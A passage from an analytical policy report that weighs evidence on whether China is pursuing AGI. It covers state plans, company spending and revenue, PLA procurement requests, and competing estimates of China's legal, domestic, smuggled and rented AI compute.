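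ChinaTalk's Skeptic notes that the details of these programmes emphasise health care, public services, city management and self-driving cars. When the industry ministry included AGI in a funding round, it grouped AGI with humanoid robots, brain-computer interfaces and the metaverse, and the projects were to build data centres with only 1,024 GPUs by 2025. American companies were then assembling clusters of about 100,000. The grouping with the metaverse also supports Trivium's view that Chinese policymakers tend to adopt fashionable technology terms and then attach practical industrial projects to them.

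The Believer replies that DeepSeek changed the leadership's mind. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, met Premier Li Qiang and Xi in early 2025. In February 2025 Gao Wen, a scientist who had once briefed Xi on AI, wrote in People's Daily that the world was moving from weak AI to strong AI. But hardware makers such as Huawei had the most prominent seats at Xi's meeting, and the premier's next work report promoted the use of large models and AI-enabled phones. Around then, the state-owned Bank of China announced 1 trillion yuan in AI finance over five years, spread across robots, new materials, drones and much else.

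Worry about dangerous AI could also be a sign of belief in it, as the Believer argues. Xi's speech at a Shanghai conference in July 2026 gives that argument some support. It is the first known speech in which he warned specifically of AI "loss of control" (失控). In DigiChina's *Forum* on the speech, Rebecca Arcesati cautions that "control" in Chinese policy can also refer to political control, cybersecurity or domestic ownership of technology, and that it is unclear whether Xi shares the concerns of researchers who fear superintelligence.

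ChinaTalk judged that the Skeptic had the better case on government policy, but said this might change if the state or major investors concentrated resources and spoke differently about AGI. Official language has since changed slightly. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI, so Trivium's 2025 argument, which relied on the absence of such mentions, no longer holds. The ultra-large clusters could become the concentration of resources ChinaTalk described if one laboratory got most of their capacity, but official texts so far don't specify who would use them.

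A September 2026 essay in The Wire China describes Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.2 as a shock to people who had inferred from Beijing's focus on deployment that Chinese laboratories weren't interested in building frontier models. The essay is right that this inference was a mistake. But a company's model reveals little about the state's goals, so the two releases do not show that Beijing has adopted AGI as its aim.

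### Secrecy, incentives and what laboratories do

The analyst Julian Gewirtz has suggested that the public plans could be meant to mislead foreigners. Sheehan cannot rule this out but doubts it, because AI Plus is the Party's main means of directing scarce money, chips and talent. A plan that misled foreigners would also mislead the officials who have to carry it out. The plans are therefore fairly reliable evidence of what Beijing asks of its wider bureaucracy. However, a small secret programme would need no public plan, and Trivium thinks it highly likely that China is doing frontier AI research for military purposes.

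The plans are most informative about how Beijing will judge officials. The October 2026 opinions make a significant rise in total factor productivity the "core indicator" of progress. Reuters' *China vows to curb tech bubbles, keep AI risks in check* (2026) reports that officials will also be held accountable for major losses from blind investment in new technology. These rules give a provincial leader good reason to support AI in factories and much less reason to risk the budget on an enormous training cluster. Even the favoured projects may lack money. Sheehan cites figures showing government revenue falling from about 25 percent of GDP in 2015 to a projected 19 percent in 2025, which leaves many local governments with little to spend on Beijing's priorities.

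Policy language is a poor guide to what laboratories are doing. Qian found state-backed researchers presenting work on AGI as a contribution to AI Plus because their funders use that language. In September 2025 the Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, described a system that feeds records of its agents' work back into model training and discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. The institute presented the system in terms of agents and the state's adoption targets, though American laboratories would probably call it a step towards AI that improves itself.

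### One frontier or two

Assumption 4 is weak if it means that the Chinese state is racing to build AGI or superintelligence first. Beijing gave AGI a single undated clause in a five-year plan but set numerical targets for the use of smart devices and agents, which a government in such a race would be unlikely to do. But Beijing wants to do more than apply other people's inventions. It has wanted original research and control of core technologies since 2018, and it now also wants better AI chips and very large clusters. Those would help China reach the frontier whatever its leaders think of AGI.

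Chinese scientists may also have a somewhat different frontier in mind. Qian finds that many expect human-level AI to come from machines that learn by acting in the physical world, which would take longer than the American route of using AI to write better AI. If they are right, a cap on the largest training runs would matter less to China, and its strength in manufacturing would matter more. But Qian suspects that the shortage of chips helped make this theory attractive, so it might lose supporters if chips became plentiful. Qian also calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", meaning interested in AGI without being convinced that it is near. This description of the government fits the documents well. But in June 2026 the State Council decided to support companies in exploring the frontier, and several of those companies name AGI as their goal.

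## What companies and the military spend, buy and say they need

Building frontier models requires paying for chips, so a company's accounts are a useful check on what its founders say about AGI. Chinese companies spend and earn far less on AI than American ones. This may be because they have different goals or because they can't get the chips and the money.

### Capital spending in 2026

Capital spending is spending on lasting assets, which for the big technology companies are now mainly chips and data centres. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the combined 2026 plans of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at $720 billion to $740 billion. Alibaba spent 50.48 billion yuan (about $7.5 billion) from July to September, 60 percent more than a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba tops revenue estimates on AI cloud growth*. Amazon alone spent ten times as much as Alibaba.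 The American figures in the table come from the Financial Times, as cited in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*.

| July to September 2026 | Capital spending | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $75.8 billion | −$33.5 billion |
| Alphabet (Google) | over $50 billion | −$9.1 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | +$18.6 billion |
| Meta | $35 billion | −$2.1 billion |
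| Alibaba | about $7.5 billion | about −$5.1 billion |

Free cash flow is the cash from a company's operations minus its capital spending. Alibaba's was negative by about two-thirds of its capital spending, and Amazon's by less than half. Alibaba's plan in November 2025 was to spend 380 billion yuan over three years, but at the latest quarter's rate it would spend about 600 billion. It launched a $10 billion share sale in August to fund computing, and wants more than 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity worldwide by 2032, over a hundred times the power of Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia. These plans show a substantial interest in large-scale computing, though Alibaba could use the capacity to serve cloud customers as well as to train models.

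Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* forecasts that China's total capital spending on AI will double in 2026 to 932 billion yuan ($139 billion). It estimates American data-centre investment at around $800 billion, roughly six times as much. Rhodium bases its forecast on companies' spending plans, and the largest part of the 2026 increase comes from ByteDance, which is privately held and discloses much less than Alibaba.

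The comparison also leaves out rented computing. When a Chinese company rents chips in another country, the owner of the data centre records the capital spending. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated in October that remote access to chips abroad could provide about a third of China's AI compute by the end of 2027, Hürriyet Daily News reports. Washington has since restricted that access.

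### Revenue

Chinese developers also have much less revenue to spend. According to an October 2026 study summarized in Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, six leading Chinese firms earn about 10 percent of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. 张's *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%* gives the figures for each company. At an annual rate, Anthropic takes in about $65 billion and OpenAI $40 billion. ByteDance earns about $4 billion, Alibaba $2.4 billion, Z.ai $1.8 billion, Moonshot and DeepSeek about $1 billion each, and MiniMax $0.8 billion.

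The totals for ByteDance and Alibaba mostly cover fees for access to their models. Alibaba reported $1.8 billion of AI-related product revenue in the second quarter, or about $7 billion a year, and using that figure would raise the Chinese share to around 15 percent. The estimates for start-ups are also rough. Rhodium puts DeepSeek's revenue at half of Epoch AI's figure, according to TVN24's *Chińskiej AI przybywa klientów ale to Amerykanie pokazują jak tą technologię komercjalizować*. But the gap is far too large for these uncertainties to explain. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, almost as much as the six Chinese firms earn in a year.

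Low prices explain part of the gap. About 6 percent of MiniMax's app users pay, compared with 5 percent of ChatGPT's users. But a standard subscription to MiniMax's video generator costs as little as 55 yuan (about $8) a month, while ChatGPT's basic paid plan has long cost $20.

Open release further reduces developers' income because anyone can host an open-weight model and undercut its developer. In August 2026 Z.ai put GLM 5.3 Flash on OpenRouter, a marketplace where customers choose among companies hosting the same model, and published the weights at the same time. A day later, twelve competitors were selling access to it. Within 20 days Z.ai's share of the model's traffic on OpenRouter had fallen from 88 percent to 22 percent. Developers have started trying to recover some of this money. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires large hosting companies to sign a commercial agreement with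 it, and Z.ai has revenue-sharing deals with several cloud companies. Open release therefore looks like a business method that Chinese companies will change when it costs them too much. It is weak evidence that they have a different goal.

### Short of chips or short of money?

Tencent's spending shows the effect of the chip shortage most clearly. Rhodium Group finds that Tencent's capital spending gradually fell in 2025 because it had trouble getting AI chips, while Alibaba could design its own and had better access to data centres abroad. Tencent spent about $1.8 billion in one quarter late that year, according to NDTV Profit's *Alibaba’s AI Arm Surges 34% Though Big Spending Slashes Profit*. In the second quarter of 2026, when more chips were available, it spent 59 billion yuan, nearly five times as much. Demand for AI also grew in those months, so the supply of chips may not explain the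 whole increase. Still, Tencent probably would not have raised its spending so quickly if it had chosen a strategy of using little computing power.

Finance is becoming a second limit on Chinese AI companies. Alibaba, Tencent and the search company Baidu had combined free cash flow of 170 billion yuan in 2025 and minus 16 billion in the first half of 2026. American companies have also run down their cash, but they can borrow more easily. Five of them raised a net $163 billion of debt in the first half of the year, mainly through long-term bonds, while Chinese AI firms rely on bank loans and share sales. Alibaba's shares have lost about 40 percent of their value this year, which makes raising money through share sales more expensive. If Washington dropped its controls, Chinese companies would probably buy many more chips but still could not match American spending.

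The Chinese state could make up some of the difference. According to TVN24, Rhodium found that state-linked sources already provide more than 60 percent of investment in Chinese AI chips and servers. Rhodium expects further state money to go to chips and doubts that Beijing will fund frontier laboratories directly. This fits the official plans, which give self-reliance in chips much higher priority than AGI.

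Electricity is much less of a constraint. Fortune reports that Goldman Sachs expects China to have about 400 gigawatts of spare power capacity by 2030, roughly three times what the bank projects all the world's data centres will need.

### What developers say

Chinese developers also describe a shortage. At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Justin Lin (Lin Junyang), then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said American laboratories had ten to a hundred times as much compute as Chinese ones. eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026) quotes him as saying that "we are stretched to the limit just from meeting daily demand", while OpenAI spends heavily on next-generation research. Growth in use makes his account of demand believable. BOFIT reports that the head of China's National Data Administration put the daily use of Chinese models at about 140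 trillion tokens in March 2026, up from 100 billion at the start of 2024.

Lin's ratio is much larger than the sixfold gap in national spending. One reason may be that China divides its chips among many developers, so the gap between individual laboratories is wider than the gap between the countries. Another may be that serving users leaves less computing power for research, though companies can partly choose how to divide it. DeepSeek puts more than 70 percent of its computing power into training, according to 张, although its chatbot has around 130 million monthly users. Alibaba has more reason to put customers first because it sells cloud services and has shareholders to satisfy.

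Other speakers at the conference described different obstacles. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, thought the world's leading AI company could be Chinese within three to five years, but said China lacked "a risk-taking spirit to define the next paradigm". Tang Jie of Z.ai suspected that the gap was widening, because American companies had strong models they had not released. Speakers put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at under 20 percent. These are the opinions of a few prominent people, and a survey of Chinese AI researchers or officials would be needed to show how common they are.

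Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, names DeepSeek's founder Liang Wenfeng and Alibaba's chief executive Eddie Wu as exceptions in an industry that talks little about AGI. DeepSeek's use of its chips is consistent with Liang's stated interest in the frontier. Wu's goals are less clear. In November 2025 he dismissed fears of an AI bubble and promised "aggressive" investment, but his statement in the company's latest results (Alibaba, 2026) is about cloud revenue, chips and agents and does not mention AGI. Lin has since left Alibaba, reportedly after a clash with Wu over how hard to push commercial products (AI Proem, *Inside China's AI Monetization Engine*). Wu may want AGI and still need Qwen to make money first.

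Companies have reasons to exaggerate a shortage of computing power. Claiming one excuses a weak model, makes a good one look more impressive, and supports requests for state help or looser American rules. They also have reasons to play a shortage down. A cloud company does not want customers to think it will run out of capacity, Beijing likes to hear that domestic chips are good enough, and companies will not disclose smuggled hardware. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, sent both messages in November 2026, when he told investors that the new American rule left everyone in China with less advanced compute and that domestic chips were improving very fast.

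A company's admission that it lacks computing power is more convincing when it could hurt the company. When Z.ai listed its shares, it said it would spend most of the proceeds on improving its models, mainly by buying chips. Weeks later, according to Antena 3's *Nici măcar giganţii AI ai Chinei nu-şi dau seama cum să facă*, it was looking for partners to share computing power with and apologising to users who had complained. A newly listed company would not want investors to see these problems unless the shortage was real.

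### Several races or one?

In Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Chan argues that China is simultaneously racing to make models efficient, get people to use them, and build AI into physical products. In testimony to a House committee, Chan (2026) says that Chinese policymakers want AI to improve many industries and are not aiming for AGI. He attributes the difference from the United States partly to this policy and partly to a shortage of chips and capital. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, treats it as an open question whether China's approach is a preference or an adaptation.

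Chan says Chinese developers put more emphasis than American developers on techniques that make models more efficient, "largely out of necessity", and that they do so to keep pace with American laboratories. For example, they store a model's numbers with as few as four bits each, which saves memory and lets weaker hardware run the model. If he is right, efficiency is one of the ways a developer with few chips competes at the frontier, so it is hard to call it a separate race.

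Chinese companies compete for users in the same data centres they use to develop better models, so a company that only wanted more users would still spend heavily on chips. Total spending therefore cannot show how much these companies care about adoption and how much about better models. Meituan's decision to train its own model, LongCat 2.0, is more revealing, because a food-delivery company that only wanted to use AI could have downloaded a free model from DeepSeek or Alibaba. Fortune says LongCat 2.0 matched OpenAI and Anthropic releases from a few months earlier.

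Physical products are the strongest evidence for a separate Chinese path. Unitree made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and "embodied AI" (AI in robots and other machines) is a key target of a new $138 billion national venture fund. But the $138 billion is the planned size of the whole fund, and the companies in Rhodium's survey expect to spend about as much on AI infrastructure in 2026 alone. *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026) found robotics jobs at Alibaba and ByteDance and two at Z.ai, but none at DeepSeek, Moonshot or MiniMax. The start-ups mostly concentrate on language models and products built on them. One of Alibaba's robotics advertisements lists a passion for AGI as an advantage, so a company can pursue both robotics and AGI.

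Chan's account fits the government and the manufacturers better than it fits the model developers. The developers spend more when they can get chips, and several are losing money to stay close to the leading American developers. This supports assumption 4 for those companies, even though the state's priorities are different.

### What the army asks for

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) publishes some of its requests for proposals. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) studied more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024 for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They used keywords and a language model to select these from a larger set of procurement documents, translated them with the model, and then read a large subset themselves. Their definition of "AI-related" is broad and includes data collection and hardware that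 might support AI. They did not count requests by type, because many documents were too vague or covered several tasks.

The army wanted software to help commanders make decisions, to combine data from many sensors, and to find submarines from sonar recordings. One request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Another was for a library of video, audio and text in at least ten languages for making deepfakes. Other units asked for tools to track satellites, search the internet for signs of unrest, or recognise faces behind masks. Probasco and colleagues noticed a particular interest in countering American strengths at sea and in space.

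Most of the budgets were small, the deadlines were often three to six months, and none of the requests was for a major weapons system. The paper interprets this as a sign of experiments and prototypes. Many of the tasks need specialised models much smaller than a frontier system, so a cap on the largest training runs would not affect most of this work.

The 2026 study says only that the PLA sought chips from the American companies Nvidia and AMD, because it leaves most semiconductor requests for later research. McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, give three examples. In July 2024 a PLA unit asked for supercomputer time from a supplier that could provide Nvidia's V100 or A100 chips. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory wanted sixteen H100s to run models from DeepSeek and Alibaba for research on electromagnetic and infrared modelling.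 A request in July 2025 was for a server with H20s. Only the 2024 request falls within the period of the larger study. McFaul and Bresnick say they have found hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026.

These documents contradict, for at least some units, the claim by Jensen Huang, then head of Nvidia, that China's military does not need American chips. They do not show how many chips the military received or uses, or whether anyone delivered a working system, and many other requests insist on domestic technology. CSET separately studied 2,857 notices of contracts awarded in the same two years, which identify the winners but do not show whether the products worked. Neither collection includes classified projects, so the absence of a military frontier model from the tenders is weak evidence that none exists. Outsiders cannot easily check the examples,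 since the original requests are no longer online and CSET withholds the references because the material is sensitive.

McFaul and Bresnick conclude that looser chip controls would help the PLA, both directly and through the commercial models it adopts. The commercial route is probably more important. Smugglers can easily supply sixteen H100s, and a cluster of that size is exactly at the 2025 draft treaty's cutoff and would not have to be declared. Export controls are more likely to affect the PLA by slowing the companies whose models it uses. Once those companies publish a model's weights, the PLA can download them like anyone else.

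## How much computing power China has

Estimates of China's AI compute at the end of 2025 range from about 1 million to nearly 5 million H100 equivalents (H100e). Part of this spread comes from uncertainty about smuggled and rented chips, but much of it comes from analysts counting different things. For example, Oracle, an American company, rents Nvidia chips in Johor, Malaysia, to China's ByteDance. Analysts include those chips in the US total if they count by owner, in Malaysia's if they count by location, and in China's if they count by user.

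### Chips that Chinese companies own

The lowest figure for China's computing power is based on what Chinese companies own. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that they held just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that their share has shrunk over time. The world total was about 20 million H100 equivalents, so Chinese companies owned a little over 1 million, compared with around 5 million for Google alone.

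Epoch AI takes chip sales by Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei and uses company accounts and analysts' reports to divide the chips among buyers. Legal sales to China are fairly easy to identify because Nvidia and AMD designed versions of their chips to comply with US rules and sold most of them to Chinese customers. Using the same data, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's legal imports at about 460,000 H100 equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 395,000 to 570,000. The estimate is least certain for the A100, which Nvidia sold worldwide before the October 2022 controls.

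About half of the legal imports are H20s. Chinese companies bought roughly 1.5 million of them, which count as only 224,000 H100e because the H20 is slow at arithmetic. But it has fast memory, and ChinaTalk calls it arguably better than an H100 for answering users. The 5 percent figure therefore understates how many users Chinese companies can serve.

Epoch AI's ownership figure also leaves out smuggled chips, chips rented abroad and chips from China's smaller designers. ChinaTalk counts about 204,000 H100e from those designers, a third of them from Alibaba's chip division, T-Head. But the figure includes some chips that were not yet running, because Epoch AI counts a chip once its maker has delivered it, often to a company that assembles servers.

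### Chips located in China

The 10 percent share for China mentioned earlier comes from Epoch AI's customs data, which track where chips end up. Epoch AI combines import records with estimates of domestic production from 2022 onwards. This includes chips that an ownership count misses, some of them smuggled, because a server can appear in China's import records even if the exporting country has no record of it.

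A speech on the website of China's National Data Administration allows a rough check of ChinaTalk's figures. According to a reader's comment under ChinaTalk's article, the speech puts the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaFLOPS at the end of 2025. An H100 runs at about one petaFLOPS (10¹⁵ operations a second) for 16-bit operations and two for 8-bit ones. The official figure therefore equals about 1.6 million H100e if officials counted 16-bit operations and 800,000 if they counted 8-bit ones. The higher number is close to what ChinaTalk's figures imply for chips inside China.

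Satellite images can confirm individual sites. At Huawei's Horinger data centre in Inner Mongolia, Epoch AI saw workers clearing land in October 2023. By June 2025 the cooling tower fans at the first building were running, which Epoch AI took as a sign that the building was in use. The site's estimated capacity rose from 19,000 H100e in June 2025 to 41,000 in May 2026 and 81,000 in August, and another building should bring it to 104,000 by the end of December.

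The images show cooling equipment, which indicates roughly how much power the machines use. The chips aren't visible, so Epoch AI infers which ones are installed from Huawei's disclosures and from which chips were available. It also assumes that the racks are about 76 percent full because that is the reported rate for the district.

Horinger has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Colossus 2 therefore has nearly 1.2 million H100e, about as much as all Chinese companies combined owned at the end of 2025. Horinger's machines draw about 2.1 kilowatts per H100e, roughly double the figure Koopmanschap and Barten use to estimate which sites satellites can spot. A cluster of Huawei's current chips is therefore easier to find by satellite than an equally fast cluster of Nvidia's.

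Single sites are a poor guide to the national total. At the end of 2025, Horinger held less than 3 percent of the Ascend computing power in ChinaTalk's count, which totaled roughly 700,000 H100 equivalents. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat the data on verified Chinese clusters as a lower bound. They left China out of a chart of planned clusters because they had too little information.

### How many chips smugglers brought in

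No one publishes sales figures for chips smuggled into China, so analysts have to work from the cases that come to light. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the most detailed attempt, estimates the total for 2024 and 2025 in two ways, one based on chips that went missing outside China and the other on chips on sale inside it.

Epoch AI lists twelve alleged cases of missing chips, drawn from indictments and newspaper investigations. They involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two cases account for nine-tenths of that computing power. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege the diversion of $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips, which Epoch AI converts into 141,000 H100e. In the other, Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 in Megaspeed's data centres. The missing 50,000 chips amount to 111,000 H100e.

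Some of these chips may never have reached China. The Super Micro indictment explicitly states that only $510 million of servers did, though other passages suggest that at least half of the $2.5 billion arrived. Epoch AI's model therefore counts between half and all of the alleged amount, and its range for Megaspeed goes down to zero. It then subtracts about another 20 percent for false or exaggerated allegations.

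Epoch AI then scales the result up to account for undetected smuggling. It assumes that about a quarter of smuggled compute has been detected, with a 90 percent range of 10 to 80 percent (a footnote gives 10 to 60). This assumption is based partly on detection rates of 25 percent for tax evasion and 33 percent for corporate fraud. Epoch AI considers drug smuggling a worse comparison because an investigator who catches a chip smuggler can often trace earlier shipments through the accounts.

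A simplified calculation shows how much the estimate depends on that assumption. Three-quarters of the Super Micro chips, half of Megaspeed's and all of the others come to about 190,000 H100e, and taking off 20 percent leaves about 153,000. If that is the quarter of smuggled computing power that was detected, smugglers moved about 610,000 H100e in total. The total falls to about 190,000 if 80 percent was detected and rises to about 1.5 million if 10 percent was. Epoch AI's full model, which draws each uncertain number at random many times, gives a median of 530,000 and a 90 percent range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Changing the detection rate alone produces almost the same range, so nearly all of the uncertainty comes from not knowing that rate.

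For the second estimate, Epoch AI multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to have restricted chips. Epoch AI assumes there were 38 to 150 sellers in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year, with a higher ceiling for the months in 2025 when Washington blocked sales of the H20. It then adds roughly a fifth for chips that users obtained elsewhere. The median estimate is 700,000 H100e, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

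Averaging the two estimates, with more weight on the one based on missing chips, gives the combined median of 660,000 H100e and the range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This range is narrower than either method's own, which is justified only if their errors have different causes. But the two methods share some evidence, so the true range is probably somewhat wider. Five of the twelve cases appear in both, and some of the servers that the Financial Times found on sale in China in mid-2025 may be the ones in the Super Micro indictment.

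Two earlier estimates are lower but fall within Epoch AI's range. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024. ChinaTalk added its own figure for 2025 and reached 452,000 H100e for the two years. The agreement between the estimates is weaker evidence because ChinaTalk started with the CNAS figure and Epoch AI adapted the CNAS model of resale. Much of the remaining difference arises because Epoch AI thinks more of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Nvidia's powerful Blackwells. News of a single case can also change the totals a lot. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after the Super Micro indictment.

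Trade records provide more independent evidence. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the prices in the Super Micro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100e. Mismatches like this can have innocent causes, such as goods passing through a third country, and not every server contains AI chips. Still, a gap this large on one route makes it hard to believe the true total is far below Epoch AI's range.

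### How many chips Chinese companies rent abroad

Renting computing power was generally legal until November 2026, but outsiders know even less about it than about smuggling. Cloud companies rarely identify their customers. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American cloud companies what share of their computing power served companies based in China, and none would say.

*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) estimates that China rents between 670,000 and about 9 million H100e. The lower bound is the total of the rentals that journalists and companies have reported, and King thinks the true number is probably near it. The upper bound starts with the 20 million H100e sold worldwide and subtracts chips that belong to Chinese buyers or to companies without a cloud business, chips reserved for American frontier laboratories, and other chips not for rent. China would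 reach the upper bound only by renting every available chip in the world.

Some of those rentals are large. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a $1.2 billion deal in which Tencent rented 15,000 Blackwell B200 chips, equal to about 37,000 H100e, from a Japanese provider. Chinese customers in Southeast Asia often sign contracts for five to seven years.

ChinaTalk's estimate in April 2026 was higher than King's, at just over 1 million H100e with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. It added up known and reported projects, then scaled up the total to allow for undiscovered ones. More recent evidence suggests that this was too high for April. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, published after the new US rule on rented compute, gives a November figure of about 1.2 million H100e in clusters large enough for frontier training. Sites in Johor and on the nearby Indonesian island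 of Batam whose tenants are probably Chinese had added about 700,000 H100e since January. If Chinese companies rented all of that new capacity, they had only about 500,000 H100e in large clusters at the start of the year. The comparison is loose because ChinaTalk changed its model between the two articles and smaller rentals would raise the total, but it favours King's lower bound.

The Institute for Progress published an estimate in October 2026. According to ServerNews's *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, the estimate puts China's total at 4.6 million H100e, including about 1 million accessed remotely. Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. shuts China's back door to Nvidia chips* gives the shares as 24 percent for remote access and 22 percent for smuggled chips. If both are shares of that total, remote access amounts to about 1.1 million H100e and smuggled chips to about 1 million. The smuggling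 figure is well above Epoch AI's median for the end of 2025, but it is plausible if smuggling continued at roughly that year's pace.

National shares also don't show how important rented chips are for building the best models. ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips make up about a fifth of all China's compute but a third of the compute suitable for frontier training, because they are newer and sit in larger clusters. It cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, who found signs of Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese laboratories. The laboratories could only have rented those chips or obtained smuggled ones. In *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by the Hindustan Times, industry insiders say that China has built several large clusters with smuggled chips, though far too few to meet the demand for training.

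### Two routes to 2.8 million

In April 2026, two ChinaTalk analysts, Aqib Zakaria and Nick Corvino, separately estimated China's total compute and compared their results only at the end. Both arrived at about 2.8 million H100 equivalents (H100e).

Zakaria added up four sources of supply: 460,000 from legal imports, 452,000 smuggled, 904,000 made in China and 1,026,000 rented. Zakaria gives a range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million for the total, which is roughly the sum of the four low ends to the sum of the four high ends. Adding them this way assumes that all four estimates are wrong in the same direction. If the errors were independent, the range would be narrower.

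Corvino's estimate is based on demand. ChinaTalk's second article estimates that Chinese chatbots, business software, recommendation systems, surveillance and other uses need 237,000 H100e running continuously. Chips that serve users are idle for part of the day, so Corvino assumes they are busy 55 percent of the time, which raises the number needed to 431,000. Training takes another 298 million H100e-hours a year, equivalent to about 70 runs the size of DeepSeek-V3's, even after Corvino raises DeepSeek's published figure by half in case it was understated. If training clusters run for four months a year at 80 percent use, training requires 128,000 H100e. The total is about 558,000 H100e.

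Corvino then assumes that only 20 percent of the chips China has bought are in use at any given moment. Dividing 558,000 by 0.2 gives 2.8 million. Assuming 10 percent would give 5.6 million, and assuming 30 percent would give 1.9 million.

This last step appears to count idle time twice, because the 558,000 already includes idle chips and the 20 percent is defined as the share of chips in use. Training uses about 34,000 H100e on average over the year, which brings the total in use at any moment, including chips that serve users, to about 271,000. Dividing that by 0.2 gives about 1.4 million, half the published 2.8 million. The match between the two articles is therefore weak evidence for the published figure, and the supply count is more reliable.

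### Reconciling the estimates

ChinaTalk's supply figures can also explain why published estimates of China's share of world compute differ so much. The table groups the estimates by what each kind of count includes. The world total of 20.2 million H100e adds the output of the smaller Chinese chip designers to Epoch AI's 20 million.

| H100e, around the end of 2025 | Owned, excluding smuggled chips | Located in China | Used by China |
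|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 460,000 | 460,000 |
| Huawei's chips | 700,000 | 700,000 | 700,000 |
| Other Chinese chips | not counted | 204,000 | 204,000 |
| Smuggled chips | not counted | 452,000 | 452,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | not counted | not counted | 1,026,000 |
| Total | 1.16 million | 1.82 million | 2.84 million |
| Share of the world total | 6% | 9% | 14% |

The share in the first column is slightly above Epoch AI's "just over 5%". The second is close to the 10 percent in the customs data, and would be exactly 10 percent using Epoch AI's smuggling estimate of 660,000 instead of ChinaTalk's. The third is about a seventh of the world's compute, although ChinaTalk calls it an eighth. The third share would be 12 percent if Chinese companies rented only King's figure of 670,000 H100e.

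Estimates of the American lead depend on what is counted. The customs data imply that the United States has about seven times as much compute as China. According to Epoch AI's ownership data, the five largest American cloud and internet companies alone have about 14 times as much as China. King, who compares only what each country owns, expects the United States to have more than 20 times as much in 2026. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* gives a ratio of roughly 16 for AI computing power, but ServerNews reports that the Institute for Progress's ratio of 16 covers only training compute. A claim that China has "a seventh" or "a twentieth" of American compute may therefore be correct but mislead readers who don't know what was counted.

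These ratios also describe countries, while CSIS's argument depends on how many chips one laboratory can gather. Epoch AI (2026) has started to estimate how much compute individual developers use, but so far only for American ones.

All these estimates go out of date quickly. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If the world's stock grew at that rate, it reached about 40 million H100e by October 2026. The Institute for Progress's figure of 4.6 million for China would then be 11 or 12 percent of the world total, so China's compute could have grown by more than half during the year while its share fell. But the two totals come from different models, and the apparent fall could be an artefact.

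The counts can also miss new kinds of purchases. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* reports that Chinese companies bought more than a million Nvidia gaming and workstation cards in 2026. These cards comply with the export rules and suit simpler tasks, such as processing a user's question before the model answers it. ChinaTalk's April estimate does not list them.

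### Finding the chips and controlling the supply

Assumption 2, that the chips can be found and counted, holds much better for legal imports and domestic chips than for rented and smuggled ones. Estimates of legal imports fall within about 25 percent of the central estimate. Estimates of domestic chips fall within about 40 percent, because the makers' accounts limit the uncertainty. ChinaTalk's highest estimate for rented chips is three times its lowest, and the range for smuggled chips is even wider.

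China used less than a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, even if its total was 4.8 million H100e, the top of ChinaTalk's range. The wide gap that denial relies on is therefore not in doubt. But Epoch AI's smuggling range leaves 1.3 million H100e uncertain, enough for more than 80,000 clusters of 16 H100s, the limit in the 2025 draft treaty.

Some of the uncertainty about China's computing power would be easy to resolve. Cloud companies know who rents their chips, and requiring them to report it would remove most of the doubt about how much computing power China uses remotely. Huawei knows how many chips it has delivered. Smuggled chips would probably stay hidden unless an agreement offered their owners amnesty.

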